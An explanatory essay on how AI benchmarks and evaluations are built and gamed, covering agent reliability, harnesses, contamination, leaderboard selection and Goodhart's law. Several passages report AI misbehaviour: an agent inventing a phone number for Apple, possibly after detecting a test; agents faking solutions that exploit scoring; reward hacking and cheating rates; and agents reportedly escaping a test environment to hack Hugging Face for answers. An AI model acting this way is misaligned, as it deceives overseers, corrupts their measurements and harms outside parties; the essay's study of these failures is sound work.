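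People would not get a perfect score either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would answer all four prompts in a family correctly 68% of the time, with one try at each. Human errors probably cluster too, which would put the true figure above 68%, but 85.8% is not obviously worse than a person would score.

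### How dependable are agents?

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so it has many chances to go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service test with simulated users.

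Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed details such as date formats, and made the agents' tools fail at random. They borrowed their four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
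- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy it keeps when the wording, data format or tools change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, such as changing a booking without permission, and how much harm results.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of results by taking the success rate p on each task and averaging

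(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of ability.

Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which averages the first three aspects. The score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model still gave inconsistent results across repeated runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

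Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers paraphrased a request. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks.

The models' confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at telling successes from failures. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is right on average, but the user can't tell from its confidence which results to check.

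The finding that reliability has barely improved partly reflects how the researchers define reliability. If an early agent always fails a task and a later one succeeds half the time, consistency of results falls from 1 to 0, although the later agent is more useful. The overall score also penalises an agent for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor but not to most users. The proportion of tasks that an agent completes in all five runs is easier to interpret, because it can rise only when the agent succeeds more dependably.

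The study covered only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and none of the models released in autumn 2026. Its basic finding, that a user can learn little about consistency from average accuracy, agrees with the results of Kelly and colleagues and with the large differences between runs in the sharding experiment.

The τ-bench results also show how a faulty test can make an agent look unreliable. The airline section originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that the agents' confidence matched their results better. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident in its solution looks overconfident.

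How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent completing 90% of its tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews everything, but unacceptable for work that takes effect without review.

### The same model in a better harness

A low score can also come from the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the system has to discover by playing. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did on it. Enabling two settings tripled the score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

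One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move. Without that reasoning, it may have to work out the rules repeatedly. The other setting, called compaction, condenses the older parts of a long session so that the model can continue. With both settings, the same model's score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

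OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since recorded similar gaps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. That run cost $26,000. The model scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that lets it keep its reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026) gives later results for two other models in *ARC Prize 2026*.

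| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The comparison for GPT-6 Astra is not perfectly controlled. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model ran at maximum reasoning effort with the Standard harness and at high effort with the adapter. Effort is unlikely to explain the gap, since the model scored higher at the lower setting.

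Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra raised the Standard score by 7.6 points, while changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37. A harness can only help a model use abilities it already has, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in giving the harness all the credit. The title would be right if a weak model scored close to 100% with the same harness.

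A common harness is fairer for comparing models, and it can still separate models that all score close to 100% with their own adapters. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%. A provider's own harness better shows what customers can get from that provider's model, if they can use the same settings. NAAIMES made much the same distinction about prompts.

A better harness can also raise a model's best performance more than its reliability. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, SimpleAgent raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts for all six models, compared with a single pass at each task. Its advantage was less uniform when all three attempts had to succeed. With Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent was more likely than another harness, OpenHands, to succeed at least once, but slightly less likely to succeed every time.

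### Tools and budgets

Tools change which abilities a model needs. With a calculator, a model has to set up a sum correctly but doesn't have to do the arithmetic. With web search, it can look up a fact instead of remembering it, so the test measures research more than knowledge. Kelly and colleagues chose single questions without tools because such a test gives more information about the model alone, though it gives less about a product that has those tools.

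A budget limits how long a system can work, usually by capping the number of tokens it may read and write. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take an agent 50,000, 150,000 and 400,000 tokens to complete. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per task the agent scores 33%, and with a limit of 500,000 it scores 100%. The lower score is correct for someone who can use only 100,000 tokens per task, but it understates what the agent can do with more.

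Testers can check for this by running the same agent at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the agent can probably do more than the test shows. If it has levelled off, more tokens are unlikely to help, though a better harness still might. More reasoning helps with some tasks more than others, as the difference between text and images in Humanity's First Exam shows.

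### Failures that have little to do with the task

An agent can also fail because of something the test was not meant to measure. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, are a common example. Suppose an agent could complete 90% of a set of web tasks, but CAPTCHAs stop it on a third of them, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. It would score 60%, and a reader who saw only the score would underestimate how well it can find and use information online.

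Even leading models have trouble with some puzzles of this kind. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested spatial ability with interactive CAPTCHAs. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of its 375 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra failed 97. The models clicked and dragged accurately, but they often misread the picture, mainly by misjudging depth. They also misread the results of their own actions, so this feedback did not reliably help them correct mistakes.

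Whether such a failure should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants to know if an agent can compare insurance offers could reasonably let a person solve the CAPTCHA and then continue the test. Someone who wants to leave the agent working overnight should count the failure, because nobody will be there to help.

### Testing agents in the open world

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that measuring some abilities requires a different kind of test. They arrange existing methods in five levels, from cheap and simple to slow and laborious.

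| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmarks | MMLU | People rarely ask a model multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat benchmarks | WildBench | The conversations are short |
| Agent benchmarks that check only the outcome | SWE-bench | The score doesn't show how the agent reached it |
| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time horizons | The tasks are set in advance and run in a closed environment |
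| Open-world evaluations | Publishing a real app | Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly |

Log analysis means reading the record of what an agent did. In an open-world evaluation, an agent usually works on one long task in a real setting, people can step in when it gets stuck, and evaluators study the logs carefully instead of relying on an average score. The levels overlap. GDPval, for example, is close to an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work, but more like an outcome-only benchmark when a model does.

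Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can overstate what AI can do because they leave out difficulties of real work, such as unexpected events and unclear requests. Benchmarks also need precise tasks and automatic grading, which makes them easy to train for.

Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. Their tasks have to be fairly short and cheap, because nobody can afford to run a task hundreds of times if each run costs thousands of dollars. Testers also can't help an agent past a CAPTCHA on each of several hundred tasks. A benchmark measures average performance, but someone who wants early warning of a new ability needs to know what an agent can do with plenty of money and support.

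Earlier open-world evaluations gave mixed results. In February 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the video game Pokémon Red, and it got stuck in one place for nearly 80 hours. Most children finish the game in about 25 hours. A year later, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic used Claude to write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the simplest program a beginner writes. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over such projects to their makers not saying what they were measuring. The compiler was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but less so as a finished product.

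### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues are part of CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who plan to run open-world evaluations regularly. The group's first evaluation tested whether an agent could build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the other steps, such as filling in Apple's forms, putting a privacy policy online and passing Apple's review.

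The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had its own virtual Mac and email, Apple and GitHub accounts. The researchers spent about eight hours setting it up and did two trial runs that did not involve Apple. Models can often recognise test-like conditions and sometimes behave differently in them, which is another reason to make tests realistic. In this case, the researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help, so that it would still ask for help when it should.

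The agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, but only about $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking every few minutes for news from Apple. Partway through, without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

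The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so a researcher had to step in. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers discovered only later. They suggest that the agent may have made up the number because it had detected that it was being tested.

The researchers intervened five times, but blamed four of those interventions on Apple's requirements or their own setup. For example, Apple blocks automated clicks on some security prompts, and at one point the harness crashed and needed a restart. Someone judging whether the agent understands the job should count one intervention, but all five matter for whether it can work unattended.

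The test also judged success simply by whether the app appeared in the store. The published app works well overall, but its sound switch does nothing and one of its advertising screenshots has obvious formatting errors. A stricter customer might have sent it back, as the maintainers in METR's study did with code that passed the tests.

Kapoor and colleagues planned a new evaluation every one to two months, on subjects including AI research, AI governance, video generation and harder software projects.

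### How much one run can show

The main weakness of an open-world evaluation is its tiny sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank agents, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

Human help makes results harder to interpret. In another experiment from the survey, the agents Claude Code and Codex tried to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both failed and produced fake solutions that exploited the scoring. Claude Code succeeded with guidance from people. Its success shows what a person and an agent can do together, but not how much the agent contributed.

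Nobody can repeat these tests exactly, either. Apple may change its rules, and a later agent may find a description of the experiment online. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so researchers can miss mistakes, as they did at first with the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues have published their logs so that others can check them. The published results may also be selective, because companies ran several of the best-known evaluations on their own products and had little reason to publicise a dull failure.

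How much these weaknesses matter depends on how the result is used. A company that wants an agent to publish its apps needs to know the success rate, which can't be estimated reliably from one run. Apple's main worry is spam, and a spammer can keep trying. At $25 per attempt, not counting the cost of checking on the review, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time would publish one app per $500 on average. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before they published it.

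## How a measure becomes a target for developers

One argument for open-world evaluations is that developers can easily train for precise, automatically graded tasks. Scores on well-known benchmarks influence which models get press coverage, funding and customers, so a developer gains from a higher score even if the model is no more useful than before.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once officials try to steer the economy by it. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people base decisions on a number used to judge social programmes, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits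 Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, to Strathern in 1997.

If Goodhart's law holds for a coding benchmark, the benchmark's scores no longer show which model writes better code. If Campbell's law holds, the development of coding models also gets worse, for example because nobody works on getting models to ask clarifying questions, which the benchmark can't reward.

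Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart. The simplest is regressional. If a score M is the true ability G plus random noise, then choosing the highest M also selects for lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, the ability to expect from a score is

expected G = average + r × (M − average), where r = variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

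If ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and noise has a standard deviation of 10, then r, the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability, is 400/500, or 0.8. A model that scores 30 points above average is therefore expected to be only 24 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, the measure works over the usual range but fails at the extremes. A coding benchmark with some broken tasks is one example. Better programmers get higher scores until, near the top, only the broken tasks are left and more skill no longer helps much.

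The causal variant occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Knowledge and exam scores may rise together in models trained on more text. But a developer who drills a model on multiple-choice questions can raise its score without adding knowledge, so a higher score no longer reliably indicates more knowledge.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Colonial officials in Hanoi once paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Similarly, a leaderboard's operator wants to find the best model, but each company wants first place and may submit many versions to get it.

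The damage from optimizing a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. Small random grading errors cause little trouble, but a loophole that gives full marks for no work is far worse because a search for the highest score will eventually find it.

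### Contamination

A model can get a high score because its training data included the answers. This often happens by accident, since benchmark makers take problems from the public web and developers train models on it.

A developer can look for contamination by comparing the training data with the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks for agents against 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check used exact matching to find copied passages, a near-duplicate search to find lightly edited ones, and a judgement of meaning to find the same problem in different words.

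Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. They can compare its results on problems published before and after its training ended, as researchers did with GPT-4 and the programming contest problems. They can also try to make the model recite a benchmark's contents.

OpenAI used recitation when it investigated SWE-bench Verified, where progress had slowed by early 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

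OpenAI first audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was tests that accept only one particular solution. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't include. One task's description covers a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

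The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every other task would score about 84%, which is the most that could be expected from skill alone. By February 2026, the leading score was already close to that.

Some models nevertheless passed tasks that looked nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task statement didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it.

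To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task, the original fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A second model rated how much the answers revealed, and another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the details away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only the task's identifying number.

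Recitation shows that a model has seen a problem, but not how much this raised its score. OpenAI found evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen, but did not estimate the effect on overall scores. Some of this knowledge is also useful for real programming, since a model that has read Django's code and release notes is better at working on Django. But SWE-bench Verified is meant to predict how models do on new bugs, which have no published fix to remember.

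OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark on 23 February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same questioning found rarer and milder contamination there, but OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after its July audit found many broken tasks. For future benchmarks, OpenAI suggests password protection, marker strings that help developers filter test material out of training data, and tasks that experts write privately. Private tasks cost more, and other researchers can't easily inspect them for faults.

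### Practising the format

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on any of the benchmark's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test when training a model. A developer might add many question-and-answer pairs to the training text, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

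"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention training practices that may prepare models for benchmark tasks. After adjusting for training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

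The researchers then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

To find out what the newer models had been better at, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the answer format of two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The usual method is to check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without listing the options.

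| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, usual method | Gap as multiple choice | Gap as multiple choice after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The questions were the same in both formats, so contamination can hardly explain a gap between newer and older models that appears only when the options have letters. Rewriting MMLU without lettered options reduced its gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more than the older ones.

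The researchers also created the gap deliberately. They trained copies of the older models on the same practice material, and the copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the originals, slightly more than the difference between the generations. Training both the copies and the originals further removed the copies' advantage.

Equal preparation also changed the rankings, moving models by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and one model by 21. The Qwen 1.5 family had seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but after equal preparation all three performed similarly for a given amount of training computation.

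Practice also affects the sudden jumps in ability on MMLU that smoother scoring could not remove. Before any practice, models needed about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training to score above chance. After practice on 64,000 questions, they needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times fewer. The smaller models already had some of the knowledge but could not show it in the required form.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU one. A model trained on 600,000 maths examples may learn mathematics as well as the format, so giving every model the same training may erase differences in real skill along with differences in test practice. The experiment shows only that this training could give older models whatever advantage the newer ones had, not that the newer models' lead was an illusion. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, though the researchers found similar results for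 36 chat and instruction models.

### Whatever a program can grade, a developer can train on

Reinforcement learning links testing and training even more closely. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic benchmark already has the tasks, working environment and grader that this process needs. Developers can build thousands of new tasks with the same structure instead of using the benchmark's own.

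Grading speed limits which tasks are practical for training. A program can run a set of software tests in seconds or minutes. An expert comparison in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, took over an hour, so one expert could grade at most eight pairs in a working day. That pace is fast enough for an evaluation but far too slow for training that needs many thousands of grades.

Published examples show training tasks and test tasks becoming more alike. The 1,535 training tasks in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* prepare agents for command-line work. The researchers checked these tasks for overlap with several benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests the same kind of work. The check was a sensible precaution, but it can only rule out copied problems. Even without copying, success on a familiar kind of task isn't equivalent to success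 on an unfamiliar one.

The scoring rule also affects training. For example, the models that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers often became worse at judging their own confidence.

Both the incentive to train on tasks shaped like public benchmarks and the method for doing so are well documented. It is unclear how much of the leading companies' training uses such tasks, because most don't publish their training data.

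### Publishing only the best result

A developer can raise a published score without more training by testing several versions and reporting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A 50-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 57% of the time.

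Singh and colleagues analyzed two million of these contests among 243 models. They found that some companies could test unreleased versions in private and publish a rating only for the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private versions from academic laboratories.

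Suppose a company tests N versions that are all equally good, and each rating has random error with a standard deviation of σ. The best rating will on average exceed the true one by

σ × e(N)

where e(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 10 points, the figures are as follows.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
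| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, which at the usual 95% level corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so ten points is a realistic amount of error. The 17-point difference would barely affect how often voters preferred one copy, but four other models ranked between them.

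If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the highest-rated one is real. If true quality and random error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of ten versions would score about 22 points above average but be only about 11 points better than average. A reader who sees only the final rating can't tell how much of it is luck.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena correctly objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. The first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. LMArena estimates a gain of about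 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which implies an error of about 5 points per rating. It also points out that a released model keeps collecting votes, which reduces the part of its rating that is due to luck.

LMArena's response on the identical copies is weaker. It notes that their margins of error overlapped, so the ratings were consistent with equal quality, but nobody disputed that the copies were equally good. The experiment showed how much two ratings of the same model can differ by chance, and a company that publishes only the higher one benefits from that difference until enough new votes arrive.

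The organisation denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, to test nine unreleased models. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, as its authors acknowledge. The organisation promised to state the policy more clearly and to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

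Another objection is that companies could withdraw poor results without publishing them, which makes it harder for readers to see how often a company's attempts fail. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on AI, thought this was the most interesting point and that the site's first reply skipped it. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every rating permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

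New votes also can't correct the score of a model that suits the site's voters better than other people. Companies with many models on the site see many of its users' requests and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In an experiment with a fixed amount of training, increasing the share of such data from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's requests. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a model as judge, so the result doesn't apply directly to votes by people. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on one source of requests may not help elsewhere.

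### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Contamination and selective reporting involve choices by developers, but a model can also learn to exploit a grader during training, which researchers call reward hacking. In the example of the web server that crashes on empty input, an agent that can see the tests could add a line that recognises the exact test message and returns error code 400. The tests would pass, but the server would still crash on a message made only of spaces.

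In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, showed agents from different developers cheating in anywhere from under 1% to over 60% of runs.

Cheating inflates a score only when the grader fails to detect it. If an agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark and cheats undetected on a fifth of the others, it scores 60% instead of 50%. Two agents with the same score may therefore differ substantially in skill.

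Agents with internet access can also look for the answers during a test. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. Removing test questions from the training data doesn't prevent this. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The same report mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

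Developers can make a grader harder to fool by changing it during training, as the user simulator UserLM-2.0's developers did with their detector. A published benchmark is harder to change because people want to compare scores across years.

### Why other skills can fall behind

All these routes are easiest to take with tasks that a program can grade after one answer. Developers can repeat such tasks cheaply, so the skills they test are likely to get the most training. Asking useful questions, dropping an early guess and writing code that someone will want to maintain for years are likely to get less, though they may improve as a side effect. The gap between benchmark scores and performance in ordinary use can then grow even while both improve.

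The evidence that the gap is growing is mixed. METR's merge study gave only weak signs that maintainers' scores are falling further behind automatic ones. In Li and colleagues' conversation test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points than the older GPT-4o, perhaps because developers have started to train for conversation or because general improvements carried over.

The kinds of work a program can grade also change over time. Simulated users let developers train models on whole conversations, and model judges can score work such as a legal memo. These methods extend training to neglected skills, but they also create new targets. A model trained with simulated users who volunteer every detail may learn little about how to question people who leave details out, and a model trained with a model judge may learn to use the formatting that judge scores highly.

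### What remains useful when developers aim at the score

Training for a test can build the ability it measures. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to preparing for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later Games did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of real bugs, with tests that are hard to pass without fixing them, should become better at repairing bugs.

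METR's merge study has some evidence of this. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length of task that models could complete to the maintainers' satisfaction roughly quadrupled. The figures are rough, but the maintainers, who had no part in scoring the benchmark, also saw progress. They saw much less than the automatic tests showed.

Benchmarks also agree with one another to some extent, which would be unlikely if each measured only how much models had been trained for it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.52). When every model first received the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to about 88% (τ = 0.76). Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore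 came from unequal preparation.

This method measures a model's potential, meaning how well it performs after each model gets the same training. That is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model. Someone who uses a chatbot as it comes needs to know how it performs without the extra training, and an outside tester often can't retrain a company's closed model.

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both studies of equal preparation, has made the broadest case for benchmarks. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that they invite gaming and that researchers may build models that exploit quirks in the data. The Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes his description of them as "the mistake that made machine learning". Benchmarks have still driven progress. In 2012, a neural network's large win on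 ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, helped set off the rise of modern AI.

Hardt's explanation is that the ranking of models stays stable even when their scores change. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet in the same way as the original, accuracy changed but the order of the models stayed much the same. A stricter check used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that its makers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was again the same, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' account of the book. On this view, a benchmark is most useful for showing which method performs better, and the percentage means little outside the test.

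The argument is convincing for the conditions in which researchers tested it. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes testing AI with human exams, accepts the argument for comparing models trained on the same data, but notes that rankings are stable only under that condition. The ImageNot experiment trained every design on the same images. Companies that sell language models choose their own training data and keep most of it secret, and Hardt's own work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner shows how much rankings can change as a result.

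ImageNet and ImageNot both test whether a model can name what is in a picture. Rankings of language models have changed when researchers kept the same questions but removed the answer options, or kept the same software bugs but shortened the bug reports. Rankings that stay stable across datasets may therefore still change when the format does.

Some decisions need more than a ranking. A buyer choosing between two coding assistants may only need to know which is better. But a hospital deciding whether to let a system advise patients has to know how well it performs, because even the best model on a list may be too unreliable. A regulator deciding whether a model can help someone build a weapon also has to know its actual level of ability, because the best model may already be too capable.

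## How test design shapes beliefs about AI

People usually form beliefs about AI from reports of test results that leave out most of the test's conditions. Suppose an agent repairs 80 of 100 software faults when it has a detailed report, the whole codebase and one attempt. The developer announces a score of 80% on a debugging benchmark. A newspaper reports that the agent can fix most bugs, and a manager who reads the story expects it to do 80% of the repair work. The manager is now assuming that the agent can handle vague requests and satisfy strict maintainers, which the benchmark never tested.

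### What people infer from a few answers

People also generalise from their own experience with a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench, and participants made 18,972 of these judgements.

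For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change what people expected of its answer to the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's expectations, and used it to find more of them. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise an expectation after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). For example, people who see a model fail an easy question about colour tend to doubt its ability in chemistry too, but a correct answer about colour does little to raise their expectations.

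This way of judging works fairly well for people, whose abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, but language models are less regular. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed a problem with almost the same wording.

Because of such gaps, a more capable model can do worse in practice. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do both arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might trust the arithmetic model only with arithmetic and the calculus model with all three subjects. If the user asked the same number of questions in each subject, the arithmetic model would answer all of its questions correctly and the calculus model only 67%.

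To measure how well people's expectations fit a model, Vafa and colleagues gave each prediction a credit of

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is the person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. A given α matches a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

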